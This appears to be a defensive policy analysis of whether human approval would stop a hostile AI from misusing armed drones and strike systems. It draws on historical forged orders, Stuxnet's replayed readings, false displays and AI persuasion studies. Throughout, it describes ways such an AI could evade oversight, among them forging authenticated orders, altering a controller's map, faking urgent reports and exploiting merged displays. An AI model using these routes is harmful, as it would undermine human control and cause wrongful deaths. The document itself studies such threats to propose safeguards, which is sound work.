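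Whether a consent requirement would stop a hostile AI depends heavily on how much of it is built into the weapon and how much is procedure. Procedure binds only the crew, so it wouldn't stop an intruder. A software setting is better, but an AI that could change the drone's software could change the setting too, and the drone would already have everything else it needed to find and attack a target. A drone that has no target-recognition software, and whose firing circuit needs an outside signal, would be much harder to turn into an autonomous weapon.

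The Pentagon has tightened its rules on one way such software might change. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction in force since September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified. A person must review and approve any change an AI makes to functions critical to safety or security. This should catch careless mistakes and perhaps some malicious code, but it doesn't cover an intruder who alters a drone's software without submitting the change for review.

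### Lost links and unauthorised control

The first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if the communications link was weak or lost, the weapon would not select and attack any target that an authorised person had not already selected. If a drone met this requirement, an AI could not have bypassed human approval by cutting the link unless it could also change the drone's software.

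The 2023 directive dropped that sentence, but this probably changed less than it seems to, because the Department of Defense still requires senior approval for a weapon with any mode in which it is meant to choose its own targets, unless the weapon is in an exempt category or the requirement is waived. A drone designed to become autonomous when it lost its link would normally need that approval, as it would have under the old text. But the old text gave designers a plain instruction, and they now have to work out the rule from the definitions.

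The safety guide still calls for a drone to enter a safe state once it has been out of contact for a preset time, and for the control unit to alert the operator immediately. The safe state depends on the mission. The guide describes an armed weapon engaging a target as safe "except to the enemy". It also suggests time limits on critical commands, which could stop a drone from acting on an order that arrives late.

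Commanders who expect jamming may not want drones that go idle when they lose contact. A writer for War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, makes this argument about the Indo-Pacific, where American forces may have to fight without reliable communications.

The 2012 version of the directive told designers to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which more clearly includes an AI that alters the crew's display without taking control of the aircraft. Neither version requires a particular device, such as a physical switch. The services must test these weapons against cyberattack and watch for later changes that call for new tests. Semi-autonomous weapons such as the Reaper don't go through the senior review, so the three officials who conduct it would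 not normally examine whether software could imitate a Reaper's trigger.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. The troops who look after the weapon have to get the code from higher command. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, quotes a weapons designer who said that bypassing the lock should be about as complex as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". According to Bellovin, the lock is meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or are under pressure, and allies. It was originally meant for allies, because the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO partners and wanted to be sure that a host country couldn't use them alone.

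The designers of these locks assumed an opponent who already had the weapon and might be a member of the military, whereas the engineers behind release consent worried mostly about faulty signals. An AI that controlled every computer at the weapon's base would still lack the code, unless someone had stored it there. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) also describes other safeguards, such as sensors that detect a weapon's environment and procedures meant to reduce mistakes and deliberate misuse.

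The protection is strongest before anyone has released the codes. According to another article in War on the Rocks, the locks are meant to keep weapons safe in transit and storage, and American nuclear controls concentrate on preventing unauthorised use before the president has given an order. The article argues that unauthorised launch becomes a greater danger after a first limited strike, because no command system can combine tight control with the flexibility that war requires.

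The protection a code gives also depends on the people who manage it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reported that the launch code for American Minuteman missiles had once been eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair had confused permissive action links with use control systems, a different kind of device. If the objection is correct, Blair's report is not evidence against permissive action links, but if he was right about the zeros, the code the crews had still kept nobody out.

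### What a code would cost a conventional force

Conventional weapons don't appear to have an equivalent to the permissive action link in general use. The encryption keys on a drone's link come closest, but an intruder who has taken over the control station can use them, whereas a permissive action link requires a code that is kept elsewhere.

The main reason for the difference is probably the scale of the harm. One unauthorised nuclear explosion could destroy a city, so governments will accept a lot of inconvenience to prevent it. Armed forces fire conventional weapons every day in wartime, and soldiers can die if a weapon meant to protect them fails to fire. Even for nuclear weapons, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, once argued that no single device could be expected to improve both safety and readiness.

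Requiring a code would barely delay some strikes. A Reaper crew already waits for a one-star officer's approval, and a code sent with that approval might add only seconds. A soldier with a small attack drone may have no such officer to call, and an interceptor might have to act before any code could arrive.

Reliability is the harder problem. If a code arrived in time for 95 per cent of approved strikes, a unit would lose one strike in 20, and jamming could make it lose many more. A hostile AI could also disarm a whole force by blocking the codes or attacking the office that issued them. With cheap drones, somebody would have to load, protect and change codes for thousands of weapons, and units in a hurry would be tempted to use one code for all of them.

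A force could reduce these drawbacks by unlocking each drone before launch, for one area and a few hours. This would work without a link and would keep an AI from using drones still in storage, but it would not protect against an AI that took over an unlocked drone in flight. The hardware check that Oktenli proposed for the Modern War Institute is closer to a lock on each shot, and it would also need the link if permission had to come from outside the drone.

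A code would be most useful against an AI that forges the operator's consent. It would do much less to stop a deceived operator, who would ask for the code himself. The lock would prevent his strike only if the person holding the code checked the request through an independent channel. Still, requiring a code brings another person into the decision, as two-person control would.

If each code released only one weapon, the lock could also limit the number of wrongful strikes. A busy headquarters would probably prefer to issue codes in batches, which would weaken that limit, as approving targets in groups does.

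## Whether a forged order would be obeyed

An AI that could not fire a weapon itself could still send an order to the people who can. Armed forces have long dealt with forged orders and have several ways to check that an order is genuine. Most of these checks establish who sent a message. They work well against an outsider but much less well against an intruder who has taken over a genuine sender's account, because the name on the order is then correct.

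### What each check proves

On an encrypted network, machines do most of the checking of where a message came from, so the person reading it rarely has to think about that. On voice radio, operators can use challenge and reply, in which one reads out a short challenge and the other looks up the answer in a secret table that changes at set times. If the answer is a single letter, a stranger would guess it about once in 26 tries, and would guess two in a row about once in 676.

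With read-back, the receiver repeats the critical parts of an order, such as the target's coordinates, and the sender confirms them. This catches misheard numbers but not forged orders, because a forger will confirm the false coordinates. People also recognise the voices of colleagues they talk to every day. If something still seems wrong, the receiver can call back, contacting the supposed sender by another route to ask whether he gave the order.

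| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open if an intruder controls the sender's account or terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted network | The message came from equipment with the right key, and nobody changed it on the way | Who was using the equipment |
| Challenge and reply | The other party has the current table | Whether the intruder found the table on the terminal, or deceived the person who holds it |
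| Read-back | Both ends have the same details | Whether the details are true, and whether an intruder altered the messages in both directions |
| Known voice | The speaker sounds like a colleague | Whether the voice is a copy |
| Call-back by another route | The supposed sender says he gave the order | Whether he had true information, and whether the other route is really separate |

A printed table is safer than one stored on a computer because an intruder in the network can't read it. The intruder might still get an answer from the table by posing as somebody entitled to ask for it. Call-back is the strongest of these checks, but office telephones and chat programs often share a network, so an officer who calls to confirm an order could reach the AI that forged it.

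### British voices on German radio

Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) forged orders to German night fighters during its night raids on German cities. The fighters relied on ground controllers to tell them by radio where to go, and in Operation Corona, British operators impersonated those controllers. Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret* describes how a listening post at Kingsdown noted the frequency when the German controllers came on the air, and stations at Rugby and Leafield then transmitted with enough power to pass for them.

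Many of the speakers were German Jews who had fled to Britain and had no foreign accent. According to SMU Physics' *Operation Corona*, they told pilots to land immediately, patrol a different area or follow a false course.

The RAF first used Corona on the night of 22 October 1943, against Kassel. It disrupted the German fighter defences, according to Phillips (2023) in *Eighty years ago this week Britain's Aspidistra transmitter attacks German morale*. The raid killed more than 5,000 people, though nobody can say how many a better defence would have saved. The Luftwaffe responded by replacing its male controllers with women, as the Secret WW2 Learning Network's *Operation Corona* recounts, and the British then put women on the air too.

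It is hard to establish how many fighters went astray or how long the trick kept working. The German countermeasure was weak because anyone listening could hear the change and copy it. A secret code would have been harder to copy, but pilots hunting bombers in the dark had little time to check one. The deception probably also did some harm when pilots saw through it, because it gave them a reason to doubt their real controllers.

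The British had to compete with genuine controllers who could contradict them. An AI inside a command network might be able to block the genuine order and send a forged one instead.

### False radio requests in Vietnam

The Vietnam War provides a rough success rate. *Working Against the Tide*, a declassified history from the U.S. Department of Defense, reports 73 known attempts to deceive US Army units by imitating their communications between January 1964 and July 1967. Nearly a third (23) at least partly succeeded. On six occasions the enemy diverted air or artillery strikes onto friendly positions, and the United States lost at least eight helicopters to such deceptions. The true rate could be higher, because a perfect deception may have passed for an accident, or lower, because units may not have reported clumsy attempts that failed.

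According to the history, operators were to blame because they usually failed to authenticate callers properly. At Da Nang air base, attackers killed a guard, picked up his telephone and announced in English that the far end of the base was under attack. Nobody asked for a code, and the other guards rushed to the far end. The attackers then did about $15 million of damage against little resistance.

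MACV, the American command in Vietnam, collected more cases in *Counterinsurgency Lessons Learned No. 64* (1967). Near Di Linh in February 1967, an American advisory team asked for artillery support. A caller posing as a member of the team then asked the gunners to shift their fire to new coordinates. The team's senior adviser overheard the call, checked the coordinates and found that they were his own position.

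The following month, a convoy requested an air strike on a suspected enemy position. A caller claiming to be the district chief said friendly troops were in the area. The strike did not go ahead, and the enemy ambushed the convoy. A forged order to hold fire can therefore be as deadly as a forged order to shoot. It may also be harder to guard against, because a crew told that it is about to hit its own side has good reason to stop before authenticating the order.

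A listener can mistake an impersonator for someone familiar. In January 1967, a caller at Camp Holloway asked the guards how many bunkers there were and how many men were in each. The guards thought he sounded exactly like Vega, the commander of their relief. But one of them interrupted to say that Vega should already know the answer, and the caller hung up. The guard had no code or second channel for checking the caller's identity, and an impersonator with better information could have avoided the question that raised the guard's suspicion.

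The longest attempt in the official history took place in January 1968 and lasted nearly ten hours. A man with what seemed to be an Australian accent entered an American battalion's radio network, used the correct call sign and said his unit was about 23 metres away. He answered challenges evasively and would not state his exact position. The battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel John Henchman, checked through other communications and learned that no Australian units were in the province. He then shelled the places the man might be transmitting from. The man asked him to stop firing on "friendly forces" and soon went silent.

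MACV called authentication "the single most effective measure" against such deception. It told units to strictly follow existing allied authentication rules, use operational codes and train operators to notice irregular procedure. It believed sound practice could have defeated every attempt.

Getting soldiers to follow the rules for secure communication was the difficult part. HistoryNet quotes a complaint that frequent changes of call sign confused friends more than enemies. Trained communicators also left after a year. The American air attaché in Laos sent most of his messages in a code he had invented. He changed it every five weeks, but American analysts could reconstruct it in eight to ten hours.

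The official history found no evidence that the enemy could read the approved codes, apart from occasionally solving a manual system that someone had misused. Modern encrypted radios automate much of the work of using codes, so a tired operator has fewer chances to skip it. An outsider who tried the same tricks today would probably succeed far less than a third of the time.

The history says the enemy succeeded because it knew American procedures, frequencies and personalities intimately, which it learned by listening. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Remembering the Lessons* reports that American troops took 2,000 documents when they captured a North Vietnamese listening unit in December 1969. An AI inside the network that had read a unit's messages for months would have the same kind of knowledge, and it could send its orders through equipment that already holds the cryptographic keys.

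### When the order arrives as data

A fire mission, which directs artillery or aircraft to attack a target, can now arrive as data. The recipient typically reads a form on a screen that gives the sender's identity, the target's location and description, and perhaps the kind of attack requested. Software may already have plotted the target on a map and worked out how to hit it. Sending the mission as data prevents many copying errors and saves time, which matters to soldiers under fire.

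But a form gives the reader less to be suspicious of than a conversation does, because he can't hear an accent or an evasive tone. Henchman could question the man who claimed to be Australian, and the man's answers gave him away. Someone reading a set of coordinates can still ask whether the target makes sense and whether friendly troops are nearby, but he will often check on a map that the same network supplies, and he may be in a hurry.

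KILSWITCH, an app for Android phones and tablets, shows how a poorly secured tool can become part of this process. It and a near-identical app, APASS, display satellite maps and let troops exchange messages. The Washington Free Beacon's *Mapping Apps Are Endangering Special Operators* cites a report that KILSWITCH could help controllers deliver an air strike in four minutes.

The US Navy investigated KILSWITCH after a whistleblower complained. The Office of the Naval Inspector General's *Alleged Vulnerabilities of the Kinetic Integrated Low-Cost Software Integrated Tactical Combat Handheld* (2018) concluded that versions in use for operations and training had significant security weaknesses that nobody had effectively mitigated. The software had begun as a research project. Its developers gave security little attention because they expected troops to use it on a small number of government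 tablets unconnected to anything else.

Then the app became popular, and one officer rated it 11 on a scale from 1 to 10. The Marine Corps issued about 600 tablets that carried the apps and still had working wireless, cellular and Bluetooth connections. Some troops installed the software on devices they had bought themselves. One automated scan of the code listed 5,269 issues. None were rated critical, and many such findings turn out to be harmless, but independent reviewers who examined a later version judged that it probably had serious problems. A Navy official nevertheless assured users by email that the apps were "safe for combat operations", which the inspector general found inaccurate and misleading.

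The inspector general also found that well-secured devices could contain the risk, and the Marines had issued 1,260 tablets of one such type. The published report is heavily redacted and describes no forged strike request. It is evidence that an insecure app reached the people who call in strikes, but not that an enemy used the app to misdirect a strike.

Warnings spread slowly. The Marine Corps sent one to its whole force in June 2018, but the Navy had sent none by late October, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Federal Investigators*. In December, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel announced in *Apps Used in Combat by U.S. Troops Were Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* (2018) that it had written to the president and Congress about weaknesses that had still not been fixed.

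An AI that controlled a JTAC's tablet might not need to forge an order. If it moved the target on his map, he would pass the wrong coordinates to the crew in his own voice, answer any challenge correctly, and confirm the read-back. Someone would have to compare the coordinates with the ground itself to find the error.

### Cloned voices and faces

The caller who imitated Vega needed a talent for mimicry, but software can now copy a voice from a short recording. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction and suspected fraud. He then joined a video call and dropped his suspicion because the people on it looked and sounded like the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. They were fakes, and he transferred about $25 million to the fraudsters.

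In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials. That summer, someone used a similar method to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. US officials said those attempts failed and were not very sophisticated.

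These cases are good evidence that recognising a voice or a face is no longer reliable proof of who is speaking. They are weaker evidence that a forged order to fire would be obeyed, because the Arup employee could send the money without a secret code from the person who asked for it, and the false Rubio used Signal, an ordinary messaging app. A drone crew would have good reason to refuse an order to strike that came by video call on a commercial app. There seems to be no public case in which a cloned voice got an armed force to fire.

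But commanders sometimes use informal channels, particularly when the official ones are slow or jammed. A general who regularly calls his staff from a personal phone is much easier to impersonate than one who never does. The remedy, which would also have saved Arup its money, is to call the person back on a number obtained beforehand, if possible on a separate network.

### How persuasive an AI can be

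An AI could also argue its case. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested leading AI models against people in 18,978 online conversations. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to.

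The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. After the debaters trained with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, the gap was still 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI increased donations over a neutral conversation by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

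Volume seems to explain most of the AI models' advantage over the debaters. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

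The AI's effect had also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers surveyed participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. That would matter little in a strike, where an AI would need to persuade somebody for only a few minutes.

Trained crews work under constraints that these participants did not have. A nine-line has no room for a 300-word argument, and the rules of engagement set conditions a pilot must meet before he may fire, however good the case for firing sounds. Radio procedure also slows an AI to roughly the pace at which it lost its advantage in the experiment. At that pace it was still as persuasive as the best human debaters, so short messages alone would not make it harmless. The participants were also volunteers with almost nothing at stake, and a person deciding whether to kill someone may be much harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues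 note that authentication may keep a persuasive AI from reaching its targets.

Warning people may also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect, even though the chatbot relied largely on accurate information. A hostile AI would not disclose its intent, but instructors could teach crews to expect attempts at persuasion. Labelling a message as AI-generated may do less, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found no reduction in persuasion from such labels.

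An AI might have little need to persuade the crew. Soldiers follow a properly authenticated order because of who sent it, as long as it looks lawful and sensible. Persuasion would be more useful earlier, with the analysts and planners who decide which houses and people to watch. They exchange long written messages, weigh uncertain reports and can change their minds over weeks, so their work is much closer to the conditions of the experiment.

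## Whether operators would notice false displays

An AI that can alter a display does not have to impersonate or persuade anybody. The crew members carry on with their work, and a wrongful strike looks to them like any other. Whether they would notice the false display depends on what else they can see and how often their equipment malfunctions without tampering.

### What happened when testers broke in

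The most direct evidence comes from Pentagon tests in which friendly hackers attack a weapon system to see whether its operators detect them and respond. The fullest public account is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The auditors read test reports on selected weapons from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from test organisations and nine large weapons programmes. Testers had found flaws that could endanger the mission of nearly every major weapon tested during its development in those years.

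In one test, the team took over the operators' terminals, so they could see the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. They disrupted it and watched how the operators responded. The audit doesn't describe the response, but an intruder in that position could learn which changes make a crew suspicious and which don't.

Other tests show how easily operators can overlook an intruder. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks, and nobody detected it. Another deliberately made no attempt to hide, and nobody detected it either. A third team rebooted the system, but the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. In a fourth test, the intrusion detector correctly identified the testers, but its warning was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. Several systems recorded the testers' activity in logs that the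 operators didn't review.

These operators were used to unreliable equipment, and the attack looked like another fault, so getting past them took no sophisticated forgery. One group of operators did notice the intrusion and tried to block it, but the testers easily got around them.

The audit could overstate or understate the problem. The auditors chose the nine programmes by judgement, so their findings can't show how common the flaws are across all weapons, and manufacturers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service. Some programme officials complained that testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that a real enemy has more time and money. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours.

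More importantly for a drone crew, none of these examples involved a false picture made to look true. In the closest one, a team made users' screens display a message telling them to insert two quarters to continue, which nobody was meant to believe. The audit is therefore good evidence that operators can miss an intruder but weaker evidence that they would believe altered video.

In 2021 the same auditors found that the Pentagon was doing more cyber testing, but that three of the five contracts they examined had no cybersecurity requirements when signed. The Pentagon testing office's latest annual report also suggests some improvement. Neither finding measures how often a crew notices that its display is wrong.

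### Stuxnet's recorded readings

The best-known attack to hide its effects from operators is Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's fast-spinning centrifuges break if the gas pressure inside them rises too far, and an early version of Stuxnet interfered with the valves that protected them. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by the American security firm Symantec, explains that the program recorded normal readings and replayed them during an attack so that the operators would not know anything was wrong. The program also stopped them from changing the valve settings.

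*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) adds that the plant's legitimate control program kept running but was disconnected from the machinery unless Stuxnet allowed a connection. While it was disconnected, the operators would have been watching a recording, and their commands would not have reached the machinery.

This version was in circulation by November 2007, and Symantec found signs that its development had begun two years earlier. Somebody submitted a sample to a public antivirus platform in 2007, but Langner writes that no antivirus company understood it at the time. Stuxnet came to light in June 2010, when a computer belonging to a customer in Iran kept restarting. A report of the fault reached Sergey Ulasen in Belarus, according to the journalist Zetter (2011). Versions of Stuxnet had by then circulated for more than two and a half years, and a side effect on one computer led to its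 discovery, rather than an operator doubting a reading.

How much damage Stuxnet did is much less clear. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. They consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but don't rule out bad manufacturing. Langner points out that no outsider knows how many of the plant's controllers were infected. The software is proof that its makers built a false display, but not of how many people the display fooled or for how long.

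If it did fool the operators, the plant's poor reliability probably helped. Albright and colleagues cite officials who said that up to 10 per cent of its centrifuges failed in an ordinary year. The monitoring screens showed a shut-off centrifuge as a grey dot, and Langner notes that such dots are visible even in official photographs of the Iranian president's visit in 2008. An operator who saw more of them could attribute them to routine failures, much like the American operators whose system often crashed.

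The broken centrifuges were still in the hall, whatever the screens displayed, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly reported how many were installed and running. Their February 2010 report implied that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups in one part of the plant. The reports showed that something had gone badly wrong, but not what had caused it. The equivalent for a drone strike would be a visit to the building afterwards, which could expose a false display and help prevent the next strike, but would come too late for the people inside.

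Stuxnet's method would also be harder to use on a drone's camera. A centrifuge plant's readings should stay much the same from hour to hour, so an old recording can pass for current data. A street changes all the time, and a recording of it wouldn't respond when the sensor operator moved the camera or zoomed in. An AI would have to generate a false scene that did respond, and keep it consistent with the weather, the shadows and everything the crew had already seen. It might manage this, but it would have many more chances to make a visible mistake than Stuxnet had. Removing one group of people from a real scene, as in the courtyard example, would probably be easier than inventing the whole street.

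### A changed battery and a returning jet

Trained people can miss wrong information even when nobody is trying to deceive them. On 5 December 2001, near Kandahar in Afghanistan, an American air controller used a handheld GPS receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position. According to press reports that cited a defence official, he then changed the receiver's battery. When the receiver came back on, it displayed its own position, but he apparently didn't realise this. He passed those coordinates to a B-52 bomber, which dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb there, killing three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

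The receiver was working and its coordinates were accurate, but for the wrong place. Reading them back over the radio would have confirmed them, since digits alone give little sign of whether they describe an enemy trench or the speaker's own position. Anyone who had plotted them on a map next to the controller's position would have seen the error at once.

The loss of an American jet in December 2024 is a better guide to a modern control room, because the people involved had many sources of information and still misidentified the jet. Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and missiles at American ships in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman, and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's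 crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived.

Several ways of telling a jet from a missile had been impaired that night:

- The ship's Identification Friend or Foe system, which recognises friendly aircraft, had a fault.
- Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets, had been down for about three hours earlier in the evening.
- The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed.
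- The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The people on watch didn't know about the first fault. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning, and that they appeared on the new shift's screens as unknown contacts. The crew also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes Navy investigators on the resulting "expectation and false belief" that the two identification systems were working. The lack of a friendly signal suggests an enemy only if the equipment would have detected one from a friendly aircraft, and here it might not have.

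The investigators concluded that the equipment did not excuse the captain, whose decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion, and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did too little to challenge a mistake. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

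The strike group's staff got the first sign of the error from its military lawyer, who noticed friendly tracks on a contact the ship had labelled as a missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The aircrews could report the error independently because they knew who they were, regardless of what the cruiser's screens showed. Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times, and TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about two minutes, so even a prompt order might not have prevented the second launch. But it had also targeted a third jet, whose crew could have died because of the delay.

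The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the cruiser's combat system, which many of its other warships also use. Officials told TWZ that the identification problem was not confined to cruisers. A shared fault could mislead many crews in the same way, as Scharre feared for weapons that run identical software.

### The missile warnings people rejected

In two famous cases, people did not believe a false display. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from an exercise scenario that had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites that would have detected a real attack. The sites had detected nothing, and within minutes the officers concluded the warning was false, although some fighters had already taken off.

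Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a warning of only five missiles in 1983, had less evidence to work with. Soviet ground radars could detect missiles only later in their flight, so he had to judge the satellite warning before radar data could confirm or refute it. The radars later showed no missiles. He also doubted the satellite system, which was new.

Other sensors showed NORAD's officers that the alarm was false, and Petrov doubted his display because the context made it implausible. They also had a few minutes to decide and a very strong reason not to act on an alarm that might be false. The Gettysburg's crew thought a missile was about to hit the ship, so waiting seemed as dangerous as firing.

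A Reaper crew watching a man's house is usually closer to Petrov's position, since it can wait without putting itself in danger. This is one of the better reasons to expect human approval to stop some forgeries. But a hostile AI could try to pressure the crew into acting quickly by adding a false report that friendly troops were under fire from the house. The crew should check such a report through another channel, even though it will feel it has less time to do so.

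These two cases also don't show how often people reject false displays. Historians write about false alarms because somebody recognised them as false. If a forged picture led to an air strike and nobody doubted it, the records may still list the strike as a success.

### A source the intruder cannot change

The table compares the five cases by what could have contradicted the false information.

| Case | What the information suggested | What could contradict it | Whether it did so in time |
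|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | The centrifuges were running normally | The machines in the hall | No; the later count showed breakage but not the cause |
| Kandahar, 2001 | The coordinates were the enemy's | A map marked with the controller's own position | No |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The jets were missiles | The aircrews, and other tracking data | No |
| NORAD, 1979 | Soviet missiles were on their way | The satellite and radar sites | Yes |
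| Petrov, 1983 | Five American missiles were on their way | His knowledge of strategy; ground radar, but only later | Yes, through his own knowledge |

In each case, the evidence against the false information did not depend on the source of the error, which is the practical test of whether a channel is independent.

Operators need an independent channel to notice false displays, but having one is not enough. The Gettysburg's crew had one and failed to use it. Someone has to check the channel before firing and take seriously any contradiction between it and the display, which is difficult if most contradictions turn out to be false alarms.

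Suppose an intruder alters the picture crews see in one of every 1,000 strikes. A second source contradicts nine out of ten altered pictures, but it also mistakenly contradicts one in every 100 true ones. In 100,000 strikes, it would contradict 90 of the 100 altered pictures and 999 of the 99,900 true ones. Only about one contradiction in 12 (90 out of 1,089) would therefore reveal an altered picture, and crews might reasonably conclude that the second source was the faulty one.

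If engineers reduced the sensor's error rate to one in 1,000, it would contradict only about 100 true pictures, and nearly half of all contradictions would reveal a forgery. Repairing an unreliable sensor therefore helps defend against deception, even if the fault has nothing to do with security. The Navy's repairs to its identification system should also help, since operators could mistake an intruder's deception for a fault they expect.

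A commander could also order crews to hold fire whenever two sources disagree, so that nobody has to guess which is right. In the first example, this would delay or prevent only about 1 per cent of strikes while exposing nine forgeries in ten. The rule would suit a planned strike on a house better than the defence of a ship under attack.

### Maven and the single picture

Since 2017, Project Maven has grown from an image-recognition programme into the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of information for staff who plan and approve strikes. Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that the best image-recognition software was not enough while analysts were "swiveling between eight disconnected screens". The new system has more than 50,000 users, from operators in the field to the president, and gives them a "single-pane-of-glass".

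Stanley, whose office runs the system, also describes a related War Data Platform as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. He credits the two with helping American forces strike about 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, and says they cut the time to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours. These are the Pentagon's own figures, and they measure speed and volume but not how often the information shown to operators was correct.

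Merging displays could make a false one easier to catch. An analyst with eight screens has to remember what was on the first while reading the eighth, and he may never notice that two of them disagree. The conflict is obvious if one map shows a signal from a man's phone in one town and a camera's sighting of him in another. Software can also check for conflicts all day, when a person would get bored. On the Gettysburg, there were signs that the jets were friendly, but the people who needed them either did not see them or did not connect them. A good combined display might have put those signs next to the contact the crew was about to fire on.

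But a system that combines sources can also hide their disagreements. To keep the map readable, it may treat two reports as referring to one vehicle and draw a single symbol. If the reports conflict, the software has to use one, average them or display the conflict. A user who sees only the symbol doesn't know that the reports conflicted. He might have noticed if the sources were on eight separate screens, although automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, affects people in that setup too.

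The merged system also gives an intruder one place from which to alter what everybody sees. An AI would have to enter eight separate networks to make eight separate screens show the same false information, but if one program draws the combined picture, changing that program may be enough. The field operator, the general and the president might then all accept the same false target, each more confident because the others agreed.

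Eight screens may not be eight independent channels, however. If they all take a target's location from one database, an intruder who changes the database changes every screen. Merging the screens then loses little protection, and may add some if the new system makes it obvious that the data came from a single source. Safety depends less on the number of screens than on whether a user can still reach the original sensors, or the people operating them, without going through the merged system.

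In 1979, NORAD's warning screens already combined data from many sites, and the combined picture was wrong, but officers could check it by asking the sites directly. A strike staff that uses Maven could keep a similar check by having the drone crew describe the scene over a separate link, or by leaving one original video feed on a screen that the merged system can't alter. The display could also show the age and source of each piece of information, which would help mainly against accidental errors. A log of every change, kept outside the system, would let investigators trace a false target afterwards, but the Army's early prototype network had no such log.

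Speed makes it harder to keep such a route in use. If a staff can coordinate a strike in hours instead of weeks, it has fewer chances to happen to notice a contradiction, and a phone call to the sensor operator begins to look like the slowest part of the process. Stanley's statement says the system is built around how people make decisions under pressure, but it doesn't describe how they would check the picture against its sources.

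An exercise could test whether operators notice false displays. Half the teams would use the merged display and half the older separate screens, and the organisers would put the same false target into one source while leaving another untouched. They could then count how many teams in each group found the contradiction before approving the strike, and how many wrongly rejected true targets. The result would probably depend on the display's design and on whether the teams knew they might be deceived, so the organisers would need to warn only some of the teams.

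## How well people catch a machine's wrong advice

Software can mislead an operator even when his display is accurate, by recommending the wrong target. Bad advice should be easier to catch than a false display, because the evidence against it is still on the screen. But the operator has to look at that evidence, and he may see little reason to if the software is usually right.

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that the report was false and that its writer had used AI. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst had asked a chatbot to examine intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot drew the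 wrong conclusion from a mixture of public sources and secret intercepts. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating this format as reliable. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and stopped the operation.

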